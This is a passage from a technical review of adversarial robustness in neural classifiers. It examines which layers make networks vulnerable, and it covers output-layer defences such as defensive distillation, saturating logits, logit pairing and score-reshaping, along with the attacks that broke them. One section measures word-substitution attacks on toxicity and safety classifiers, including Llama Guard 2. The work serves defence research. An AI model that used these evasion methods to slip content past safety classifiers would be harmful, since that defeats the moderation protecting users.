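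A fixed extractor limits the guarantee that any head can achieve, linear or not, because a new head can move the boundary to the middle of the gap between two feature vectors but can't move the vectors further apart. If two images of different classes have feature vectors 4 apart, the head's tolerances around them can add up to at most 4, since otherwise the regions they cover would overlap. With *L* = 50, the average guarantee for the pair is then at most 0.04.

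The rule also applies at any cut through the network, with the layers before the cut as the extractor and those after it as the head. The *L* of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.2 could stretch them by a factor of 38 in total, compared with 6.7 if each layer's factor were 1.1. Halving the constant of any one layer doubles the guarantee, so the inequality alone gives no reason to blame one layer more than another.

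An earlier theoretical paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016), traces the vulnerability to the features. It splits both the network and the human annotator into a feature extraction step and a simple decision function, and asks when the network resists every change that is small in the human's feature space. It concludes that learning the right features is the key, and that a single unnecessary feature can be enough to destroy robustness. For example, a person who reads a handwritten "0" ignores the background pixels. If the network has a feature that depends on the background, an attacker can change that feature freely without the person seeing a different digit. A head could give the feature a weight of zero, but ordinary training does not favor this if the feature helps on the training images.

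Their conclusion depends partly on how they divide the network. They define the decision function as something simple, such as a linear rule, so nearly all of a deep network counts as feature extraction, and it is to be expected that most of the vulnerability arises there. Finding out which layers matter requires changing some layers while keeping the others fixed.

### Retraining one part of the network at a time

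In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained parts of image classifiers from the VGG and ResNet families to find which layers make them vulnerable. They divided each network into six modules at the points where it reduces the resolution of the image. They first trained the whole network, either on ordinary images or adversarially. Then they chose a cut-off, reset all the modules on one side of it to random weights, and retrained those modules with the other training method while keeping the rest frozen. This produces four experiments, because they could retrain the modules before or after the cut-off, either adversarially or on ordinary images.

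The experiments used VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used seven steps of PGD with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and each batch during retraining had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The networks became robust only when the early modules had been adversarially trained, in either the first round or the second. Adversarially retraining only the late modules gave no robustness when the early modules had seen only ordinary images. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on ordinary images removed its robustness but had little effect on its clean accuracy.

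The inequality may explain why the late modules failed. If the frozen early modules turn a small pixel change into a large feature change, the rest of the network needs a very large *r*, which the fixed features may not allow. A new output layer on an ordinarily trained extractor is the most extreme case, since every layer before it is frozen.

Siddiqui and Breuel also moved the cut-off through ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest single gain, and the benefit levelled off after about seven layers. They then tried every combination of modules and found no pairing of early and late ones that worked better than a single cut. In another test, they reset individual layers of trained ResNet-50 networks. Resetting an early layer of an ordinarily trained network tended to make the network more robust, and resetting a layer hardly ever made a network more vulnerable.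 These results suggest that ordinary training creates much of the sensitivity in the early layers.

The later modules mattered more on Imagenette, which has ten ImageNet classes at a resolution of 224 by 224, than on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet, where the only network was a ResNet-50 trained with a single-step attack at 4/255, the middle modules contributed much of the robustness, and the first ones were not enough by themselves. Retraining that left out the first two modules still gave poor results. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest two reasons why later modules matter more on larger images. Objects cover more pixels, so the network has to combine information over a wider area to recognise them, and most of the adjustable weights are in the later modules. Their summary, that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient, fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet.

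They evaluated every network with 200 steps of PGD from a single starting point, and argue that a stronger attack was unnecessary because they only wanted to compare layers. This is right for the networks with retrained late modules, which did poorly even under this attack. The robustness that came from the early modules is less certain, because a stronger attack might reduce it, and might not reduce it equally at every cut-off.

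They also compared the features of clean and adversarial images inside a ResNet-50, using t-SNE, a method that compresses long vectors into points on a plane while keeping neighbours together. In the ordinarily trained network, the two sets of features already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped by the fourth. This suggests that an adversarial picture of a cat that the network calls a dog produces features unlike those of any ordinary image, including real dogs. In the adversarially trained network the two sets matched closely, so the attacks that still succeed there probably imitate real features. t-SNE plots don't represent distances reliably, so these show only that the two sets are distinguishable. But if the observation is right, a head that rejects unfamiliar feature vectors should catch more attacks on an ordinary extractor than on a robust one, at least until the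 attacker learns to avoid unfamiliar features.

### An ordinary head on robust features

One of the four experiments is directly relevant to the case against linear heads. Siddiqui and Breuel kept the early modules of an adversarially trained network, retrained the late ones only on ordinary images, and found that the network kept much of its robustness.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues had turned a similar observation into a method in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2019). Transfer learning means reusing the extractor from one task for another, usually because the second task has too few labelled images to train a whole network. The researchers froze the extractor of an adversarially trained network and trained a new linear output layer on ordinary images of the new task. The new classifier kept much of the old one's robustness. It needed no adversarial training of its own,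 which saves most of the computation. Retraining all the layers on the new images can raise clean accuracy but can also reduce robustness, so for that case they added a penalty that keeps the new features close to the old ones.

The inequality also accounts for this. Freezing the extractor keeps *L* unchanged, while the new head determines *r*. The new head's margins may be narrower than those of an adversarially trained head, so some robustness can be lost. But a weighted sum trained in the ordinary way evidently preserves much of it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the linear output layer is the main cause of adversarial examples. Experiments that swap heads on the same frozen features test whether a different head would preserve more.

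### Repairing activations

Three studies from 2025 keep the weights fixed and switch off or overwrite activations, the values that a network's units compute, while the network processes adversarial inputs. They then count how many misclassifications this corrects. None reports an attack that accounts for this intervention, so their results show only which layers a given attack relied on. This is a narrower finding than that of Siddiqui and Breuel, who attacked each network after changing it.

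In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) first traced the effect of adversarial changes through a 12-layer vision transformer. They altered 500 images so that the final representation of each imitated that of an image from another class, then compared each image's representations before and after the change, layer by layer. The two representations were almost the same in layers 0 to 2 and became less similar in layers 3 to 8. In the last three layers, the altered image's representation came to resemble its target's.

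They then looked for units that were among the most influential for an adversarial image but not for the clean one, and multiplied their activations by a small number, such as 0.1. On a hundred ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy against 100 steps of PGD from 11.7% to 71.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. Doing this in layer 0 alone recovered most of the accuracy. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until they reached about layer 3.

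The damage is largest in the late layers, and repairing it there does not work. Amplification explains both facts, since a small error in layer 0 can grow through eleven more layers. But an attack fits its perturbation to the exact behaviour of the network, and almost any disturbance in layer 0 changes the input to every later layer, so a repair there could also spoil the attack without removing the weakness. A fresh attack on the repaired network would distinguish between these explanations. Islam and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible reason why the repair did so little against FGSM.

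*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) repairs networks layer by layer and scores each layer separately. Its system records the activation of every unit on clean and adversarial inputs. It turns off units that respond only to adversarial inputs and sets others to a value typical of clean inputs. It keeps only the changes that raise accuracy under attack by more than they lower it on clean data. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three attacks, after repairs to one part of the network at a time.

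| Part repaired | FGSM | PGD | APGD on the DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.08% | 7.15% | 2.95% |
| First convolution | 14.30% | 11.10% | 3.38% |
| First normalisation step | 21.04% | 21.00% | 3.33% |
| Block 1 | 35.22% | 13.04% | 16.88% |
| Block 2 | 45.34% | 60.73% | 25.07% |
| Block 3 | 58.19% | 46.21% | 3.47% |
| Block 4 | 11.72% | 7.59% | 3.33% |
| Average pooling | 11.60% | 7.49% | 3.49% |

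Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that repairs to early layers have the most influence, but in their results for this network, repairs to middle layers gained the most. Repairs to the output of average pooling, the feature vector that the linear head receives, gained about half a point or less against these attacks. The feature vector may still contribute to the vulnerability, because the method may be unsuited to late layers. The typical value used for repairs comes from clean inputs of all classes together, and late features differ strongly between classes, so moving a damaged cat feature towards the average of all ten classes is unlikely to restore the features of a cat.

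Repairs to early layers helped most on MNIST, where repairing layer 0 of a small network raised accuracy under FGSM from 5.30% to 63.70%, compared with 10.80% and 9.00% for the two hidden layers. But layer 0 in that network is the list of pixels, so repairing it amounts to cleaning the image before classification. Repairs to late layers can also help. In a malware detector trained on the Ember dataset, repairing the last of ten layers raised accuracy under attack from 0.05% to 45.71%, though repairing the first layer raised it to 77.16%.

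The third study, *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025), examined classifiers that label comments as toxic or harmless. For each classifier, they made adversarial comments by replacing words, then switched off one attention head at a time. Attention heads move information between words within a transformer layer and are not part of the output layer. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model trained here on the Jigsaw collection of human-written comments, switching off one attention head in layer 6 raised accuracy on the adversarial comments from almost zero to about 70%. The most vulnerable attention head was in layer 9 of 12 in BERT, a similar model, and in layer 1 of 32 in Llama Guard 2, a much larger safety classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that the most vulnerable head is closer to the input in larger models, but three models of different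 designs are too few to establish a trend.

The 70% is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that called every comment harmless would score at least 76% on the same successfully attacked comments. The RoBERTa attack succeeded on 2,415 of 7,400 comments, and only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic to begin with, so at least 1,832 of the successful attacks (76%) involved harmless comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's further tests indicate that the silenced attention head mainly detects toxicity. Silencing it together with the next most vulnerable head lowered clean accuracy by 1.67 points when a tenth of the comments were toxic, and by 36.88 points when nine tenths were. Much of the recovery may therefore come from the classifier becoming less likely to call any comment toxic. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements, the attacked comments for RoBERTa were nearly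 balanced between the two classes, and silencing the best single attention head recovered only 23.5 points.

### When the lower layers are already stable

If the extractor causes most of the vulnerability in ordinary networks, a network with a stable extractor should be more robust even with a linear output layer. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the hidden layers of a small network one after another, each with a loss that controls the ratio of the distances between classes to the distances within them, and then trained an ordinary linear readout. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM fell more slowly than in a network of the same kind trained in the usual way, and the deeper hidden layers gave more robust predictions than the shallower ones. But FGSM is a weak attack, and the units in this network flatten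 out at large values, which can shrink the gradient that FGSM needs.

Bochkanov (2020), in *On Sparse Connectivity, Adversarial Robustness, and a Novel Model*, replaced the weighted sum in the middle of the network. A conventional unit can detect that two features *A* and *B* are both present by computing ReLU(*A* + *B* − 1). If both features are 0.6 and an attacker raises each by 0.05, the output rises from 0.2 to 0.3, twice the size of either change. Bochkanov's unit takes the minimum instead, so its output rises only from 0.6 to 0.65. To detect that at least one feature is present, it takes the maximum. He proves that, among functions that never decrease when an input increases, the minimum and the maximum are the only ones that perform these two tasks on values between 0 and 1 without the output ever changing by more than the largest input change.

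This property still holds when layers are stacked. A layer of such units with weights of 0 or 1 has an *L* of at most 1 in the l∞ norm, and so does a stack of ten such layers. But plain sums accumulate small changes, and Bochkanov points out that a second layer of sums can multiply the change by the number of inputs again.

His network has one layer of convolutions, then one or two layers of these units, then an ordinary linear classifier. He calls the linear classifier the only place where significant adversarial instability enters the model, and expects any attacker to target it. He infers this from the design and did not measure the layers separately. The initial convolutions are also weighted sums, over patches of up to 6 by 6 pixels, and can amplify a change to a limited extent.

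Even so, a small calculation makes his claim plausible. Suppose the linear classifier reads 800 features with weights of size 0.1, and the score for an image is 2.5 above the point where the decision flips. If an attacker can move every feature by *r*, the score moves by up to 800 × 0.1 × *r*, so the decision holds as long as *r* is below 0.031. With *L* = 1, the whole classifier then tolerates a change of 0.031 in every pixel, almost exactly 8/255. Any further improvement in the guarantee has to come from the last layer, because the layers below no longer amplify changes.

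On SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, Bochkanov attacked the network with 20 steps of PGD. At an l∞ budget of 0.02, its error rate was 34.1%, compared with 55.6% for an adversarially trained network and 96.4% for an unprotected one. At 0.03 it was 51.1%, hardly better than the 52.8% of a newer form of adversarial training. He took the figures for the other networks from other papers, so the architectures and attacks differ. The result is also doubtful because PGD may have missed many adversarial examples. The gradient of a minimum or maximum passes through only one of its inputs, and is zero where the unit has reached its upper limit of 1.

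### Whether the findings conflict

Siddiqui and Breuel find the weakness in the early layers, while Bochkanov finds it in the last one. The two results are compatible because they are about different networks, and both would follow from the same inequality. In an ordinary network, *L* is large, and no reasonable increase in *r* makes up for it. Bochkanov's design keeps *L* small, so the linear classifier's *r* becomes the limit. Together, the results suggest stabilising the extractor first, because a better head helps little until that is done.

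The disagreement about where in the extractor the weakness lies is harder to settle. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Siddiqui and Breuel point to the first few layers, while the DeepProv repairs point to the middle blocks. These results can differ because retraining tests which layers must change before the network can withstand a new attack, while a repair shows where a change can still undo an old one. The retraining experiments are the better guide for designing a defence, because a real attacker would attack the finished network.

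For output layers, the retraining results favour two of the explanations already given for the accuracy of Wang's distance head. One is that training with the new head changed the extractor, and the other is that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that still exist.

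## Output layers that hide gradients or scores from the attacker

An attacker who has the whole model can search for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss, while one who can only send queries follows the returned scores. Several changes to the output layer remove these signals, so the search can fail even when adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget.

### Defensive distillation

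Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate a larger one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by making both networks the same size. In their method, softmax divides every logit by a number *T*, the temperature, before exponentiating. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. For the cat photograph, they change from 0.615, 0.373 and 0.011 at *T* = 1 to 0.358, 0.349 and 0.293 at *T* = 20. The defence has four steps.

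1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature, and keep its probabilities as "soft" labels. A badly written 7 might be labelled 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

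Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to stop the network from fitting individual images too closely. They also showed that each derivative of the probabilities with respect to the pixels contains a factor of 1/*T*, so a high temperature makes the output less sensitive. But this derivation holds the logits fixed, although training changes them. They assumed that the weights would preserve the lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, and wrote that this needed further analysis.

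Defensive distillation was tested with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. JSMA picks the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class and stops when that class has the highest score or when it has changed 112 input values. The attack tried to push 100 test images into each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at temperature *T* = 100 cut its success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. As the temperature rose, the success rate on MNIST fell steadily at first, from 91% at *T* = 1 to 24.67% at *T* = 5 and 1.34% at *T* = 20. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distilled networks also resisted FGSM.

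### Why the gradient vanished

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class *i* is *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is the sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by its *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ.

If the correct class's logit exceeds that of the only other class by 5, its probability is 0.993, and the factors that softmax contributes to the loss gradient are about 0.007 in size, which is small but usable. If training at temperature *T* = 100 makes the logits a hundred times larger, softmax still receives the same values during training, because the logits are divided by *T*. When the temperature returns to 1, the gap is 500 and the exact factor is about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer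 stores a zero. FGSM and PGD under an l∞ budget use only the signs of the gradient's entries, so they could work with a tiny gradient but not with one that is zero.

The logits of real distilled networks do grow in this way. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at *T* = 100.

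In their original experiments on CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues found an average gradient size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of 10,000 test images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at temperature *T* = 100. They took such reductions, by factors of up to 10³⁰, as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input. But they used 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent 10⁻⁴⁰ at full precision, so the more likely explanation is that softmax had saturated.

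The last step of the procedure, returning to *T* = 1, cannot add any robustness. Dividing the logits by *T* during training is equivalent to using a linear head with weights *W*/*T* and constants *b*/*T*. Returning to *T* = 1 multiplies those weights and constants by *T*, as the earlier cat example did with a factor of 100, and changes no decision. Any real gain in robustness would have to come from training on the soft labels.

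### How attackers got it back

Carlini and Wagner first repaired the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, which took gradients of the softmax output that were zero. JSMA in its original form uses the logits instead, but it also fails on distilled networks because it treats every change in a logit as equally important, a flaw that larger logits make worse. It may leave a pixel unchanged even though changing it would raise the target class's logit from 10 to 20, because the same change would raise another class's logit from −40 to −20, which is still too low to affect the prediction.

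Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack mainly by dividing the logits by *T* before the softmax, which brings the gradient back to a normal size. They also simplified the formula for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. On MNIST, the repaired attack reached its target class on 96.4% of attempts against a network distilled at *T* = 100, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average. They say the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it shows no sign that distillation protects a network.

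Their next attack did not need to know the temperature. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack. For a target class *t*, its margin term is

max(maxᵢ≠ₜ *z*ᵢ − *z*ₜ, −κ)

where κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed all the others. Softmax plays no part in it. If the logits are a hundred times larger, so is the gradient, and the search for the constant that balances this term against the size of the change compensates for that. The attack found an adversarial example for every image it tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average l2 size of the changes it needed.

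| Data and target class | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random target | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, easiest target | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". This understates the CIFAR-10 result, where the change needed to fool the network roughly doubled to 0.36, though that is still within the usual l2 budget of 0.5. The temperature probably didn't cause the increase, because when they trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the size of the change needed was −0.05. The soft labels may have helped a little on CIFAR-10, or the two networks may have differed by chance.

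They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients, by making adversarial examples for an ordinary network and trying them on the distilled one. With κ = 40, practically all transferred. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 had been enough, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the logits had been divided by *T*.

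*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which shares authors with the paper that introduced the defence, accepts that attackers can evade it and proposes a variant. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the variant adds a measure of uncertainty and an extra class for adversarial inputs, so it tries to recognise attacks as well as resist them. The passage on distillation in the 2025 survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues still repeats the original claim that the defence cut attack success from 95% to under 0.5%, without mentioning that later attacks succeeded.

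### Confidence is a poor measure of an attack

Saturation also misleads anyone who judges an adversarial example's strength by the network's confidence in the wrong class. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, argue that the softmax output is a poor indicator of this strength and that existing attacks can easily manipulate it. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) illustrates the problem with 1,000 adversarial examples for a ResNet-50. Over 100 steps of either an iterated FGSM or the Carlini-Wagner attack, the largest logit kept rising after the softmax output had reached one.

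In the transfer experiment, examples made with κ = 40 transferred to the distilled network more reliably than those made with κ = 20, but an evaluator who compared their probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic would see no difference. With two classes, a logit gap of 20 gives the wrong class a probability of 0.999999998, and a gap of 40 gives it one even closer to 1. Both are stored as exactly 1.

### Saturating activations on the logits

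Distillation flattens the loss for the correct class but leaves the loss for every other class steep. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the target class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the target's logit is *p*ₜ − 1, where *p*ₜ is the target's probability. If *p*ₜ is close to 0, the derivative is close to −1, however large the logits are.

In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) tried to close this gap by placing a saturating function between the linear layer and the softmax. They used either the sigmoid, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps every logit to between 0 and 1, or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps it to between −1 and 1. As in distillation, they divided the logits by a high temperature during training (50 for CIFAR-10) and omitted the division afterwards.

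The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(*z*)(1 − σ(*z*)). If dividing the logit by 50 during training gives 5, the derivative is about 0.007, and the network can still learn. Without the division, the logit is 250 and the derivative is about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Training pushes the logits of the wrong classes towards large negative values, where the sigmoid is equally flat. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is therefore zero for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

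The table gives the success rates of their attacks on CIFAR-10. The FGSM variants had an l∞ budget of 3/255, and the last two attacks had an l2 budget of about 0.8.

| Attack | Ordinary | Distilled | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, any wrong class | 72.38% | 13.88% | 4.07% | 1.64% |
| FGSM, targeted | 22.84% | 21.36% | 0.56% | 0.23% |
| Iterated FGSM, any wrong class | 93.53% | 15.01% | 2.61% | 0.95% |
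| Iterated FGSM, targeted | 57.36% | 57.22% | 0.46% | 0.22% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 2.93% | 1.36% |
| DeepFool | 99.98% | 99.76% | 2.22% | 0.87% |

The results for the distilled network show a clear symptom of gradient masking. Targeted iterated FGSM made the network assign a chosen wrong class to 57.22% of the images, but the untargeted version caused errors on only 15.01%. Every targeted success is also a misclassification, so an untargeted attack that worked properly would have succeeded at least as often.

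The low figures for the sigmoid and tanh networks have the same cause. Both functions always increase, so they preserve the order of the logits. Removing the function from the trained network therefore leaves its decisions unchanged, apart from ties that rounding may create when two logits are both very large. An attacker who has the whole model can apply the Carlini-Wagner loss to the logits before they enter the function. Tuna and colleagues assumed that the attacker would use the model as it is, and their Carlini-Wagner attack probably worked on the squeezed values, whose gradients are zero.

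Vanishing gradients are enough to explain why DeepFool fails, because it needs a gradient to estimate where the decision boundary is. The paper attributes the failure to the output layer's added nonlinearity, but a function that preserves the order of the logits cannot move the boundary. The effect of a larger budget also fits vanishing gradients. Doubling the l∞ budget raised the success of untargeted FGSM from 72.38% to 80.58% on the ordinary network, but on the sigmoid network it went from 4.07% to 4.04%.

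Tuna and colleagues say that they intend to mask the gradients. They also say that Square Attack can break such defences, but they report no results for it or for any transfer attack. Their experiments therefore show only that common attacks fail when run unmodified. Clean accuracy fell from 83.95% to 82.37% with the sigmoid and to 80.15% with tanh. The probabilities also lose most of their use. With ten classes, softmax can return at most e/(e + 9) = 0.232 for the sigmoid network, and Tuna and colleagues report that every prediction comes out at about this maximum.

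### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Kannan and colleagues, leaves the output layer unchanged and adds a penalty to the training loss. Adversarial logit pairing combines adversarial training with a penalty proportional to ‖*z* − *z*′‖², where *z* and *z*′ are the logits for an image and for its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits themselves. These last two methods take less compute and don't require adversarial examples.

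Kannan and colleagues claimed that adversarial logit pairing had the best accuracy of the time under both white-box and black-box attack, including on ImageNet, where adversarial training took a lot of computation. They also reported that, on two datasets, clean logit pairing resisted black-box PGD attacks almost as well as adversarial training did.

In the cat example, the clean logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" were 2.5, 2.0 and −1.5, and the altered ones were 2.2, 2.3 and −0.9, so the differences are 0.3, −0.3 and −0.6. A training step that reduces the pairing penalty raises the altered image's cat logit and lowers its dog logit, as intended. But it also lowers the clean image's cat logit and raises its dog and truck logits. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that this effect on the clean image is the main one, which would make pairing closely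 related to squeezing and to label smoothing (training on labels slightly softer than 0 and 1).

A network can also reduce the penalty without becoming more stable. In the example, the penalty is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.54 before weighting. Halving all the logits reduces it to 0.135 without changing any decision. Cross-entropy discourages this, because smaller logits mean less confident answers, but the penalty alone does not distinguish a stable network from one with small logits.

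Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing make the attacker's optimisation harder without providing actual robustness. The logits in these networks are small, so the cause can't be the saturation that defeated attacks on distilled networks. The network may instead learn logits that barely change near each training image but change abruptly further away. PGD would then start where the loss is almost flat, and its success would depend on its starting point and the number and size of its steps. Consistent with this, Mosbach and colleagues report that the result of a PGD test depends heavily on its settings.

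Adversarial logit pairing did slightly better. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that it may provide some robustness, especially together with adversarial training, but that the gain is much smaller than originally claimed. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) also re-examined the method, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that PGD can circumvent it if the attacker takes enough steps. The two methods that require less computation therefore have no demonstrated benefit, and adversarial logit pairing is at best a modest addition to adversarial training.

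### Making scores less informative

A black-box attacker doesn't compute the model's gradients, so a flat loss doesn't stop the attack as long as the scores still change measurably. A typical score-based attack, such as Square Attack, keeps a trial change to the input only if it lowers the margin. The margin is the score of the original class minus the highest other score, so it falls below zero when the attack succeeds.

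The operator of the model can disturb this search by rounding the scores. Suppose a service returns probabilities with two decimal places. With two classes, any logit gap above about 5.3 appears as 1.00. An attacker who starts at a gap of 8 and tries changes that each lower it by 0.05 cannot tell them from useless ones. Larger changes may visibly alter the scores, and the scores become informative again once the gap is well below 5.3. Rounding therefore hinders the attacker most at the start of an attack on a very confident network.

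Adding random noise to the scores makes single comparisons unreliable. Suppose the noise in the margin has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a candidate image lowers the true margin by 0.02. Comparing one noisy reading per image is then correct only about 56% of the time. If the attacker sends each image 200 times and averages the readings, the comparison is correct about 98% of the time. This averaging is the black-box counterpart of expectation over transformation, and it multiplies the number of queries per step by 200. If the service always returns the same noise for the same image, repetition doesn't help, and the attacker has to average over slightly different images instead.

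### Sending the search the wrong way

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, reshape the scores so that an improvement looks like a setback. The method, AAA for short, runs after the network and leaves its weights alone. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ, with τ = 6 in their experiments, and finds the midpoint *m* of the interval that contains the true margin *l*. In the linear version, the service then reports a margin of

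*m* − (*l* − *m*)

which reverses the order within each interval. A true margin between 0 and 6 has the midpoint 3, so a margin of 5 becomes 1, and a margin of 4 becomes 2. An attacker who has lowered the true margin from 5 to 4 sees a rise and discards the change.

AAA then adjusts the logits in 100 small optimisation steps until they match both the false margin and a corrected confidence. It corrects the confidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen so that, for example, predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. An ordinary user therefore gets the usual label with a more accurate confidence.

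The linear version is easy to defeat once the attacker knows about it. Within an interval, the attacker only has to look for increases instead of decreases. If the attacker also knows τ, the true margin follows from the reported one by subtraction: a reported 1 must mean 5. Chen and colleagues therefore offer a second version for attackers who adapt, which reports

*l* − 0.7τ sin(π(1 − 2(*l* − *m*)/τ))

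The table shows what both versions report as the attack approaches the decision boundary.

| True margin | Reported, linear version | Reported, sine version |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

With the sine version, an attacker who accepts only decreases in the reported margin gets stuck near a true margin of 4.5, and one who accepts only increases gets stuck near 1.5. The reported margin also no longer determines the true one, because a reported margin of 3 can come from three true margins in the same interval.

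On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a WideResNet-28 protected by AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for the best previous defence, an adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues also report an advantage over eight other defences across eight models and six score-based attacks. They state that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness, so the two accuracies are not directly comparable. The adversarially trained network has fewer adversarial examples within the budget, while AAA makes existing ones harder to find with score-based attacks.

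Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke the sine version with a small change to the attack. The attacker looks for decreases in the reported margin until a set number of attempts in a row fail, then looks for increases in the same way, and keeps alternating. In the table, this leads from 5.5 through 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 to the boundary. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Near 4.5 the reported margin rises in both directions, so the search can also turn back towards 5.5, which may be one reason the defence did not collapse completely.

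Fu and colleagues propose a replacement in which the reported margin jumps back and forth between two lines. Each interval of length τ contains many narrow strips. If the true margin lies at a distance *u* above the start of its interval, then the service reports, measured from the same starting point,

*h*τ + (1 − *h*)*u* in every other strip, and *h*τ − *h**u* in the strips between them

where *h* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With τ = 8, *h* = 0.3 and ten strips, true margins of 4.2, 3.6, 2.8 and 2.0 become 5.34, 1.32, 4.36 and 1.80. On the upper line the reported margin falls as the true margin falls, and on the lower line it rises. An attacker who cannot tell which line a score came from does not know whether to accept an increase or a decrease. Fu and colleagues report that on ImageNet this defence outperformed both AAA and a defence that adds noise to the input, even under the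 worst adaptive attacks they considered.

However, the defence depends on keeping τ and *h* secret, because an attacker who knows both can recover the true margin exactly. Within an interval, the upper line only produces values above *h*τ and the lower line only values below it, so the attacker can tell which line a reported value lies on and invert that line's formula. In the example, *h*τ is 2.4. A reported value of 5.34 therefore lies on the upper line, and the true margin is (5.34 − 2.4)/0.7 = 4.2. A reported value of 1.32 lies on the lower line, and the true margin is (2.4 − 1.32)/0.3 = 3.6.

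### Attacks that ignore the scores

Rounding the scores, adding noise to them or reshaping them does not move the decision boundary, provided the highest-scoring class stays the same. An attacker can ignore the scores and use only the label, as the Boundary Attack does, so none of these methods can protect a model better than returning labels alone. Fu and colleagues therefore say that their method neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks.

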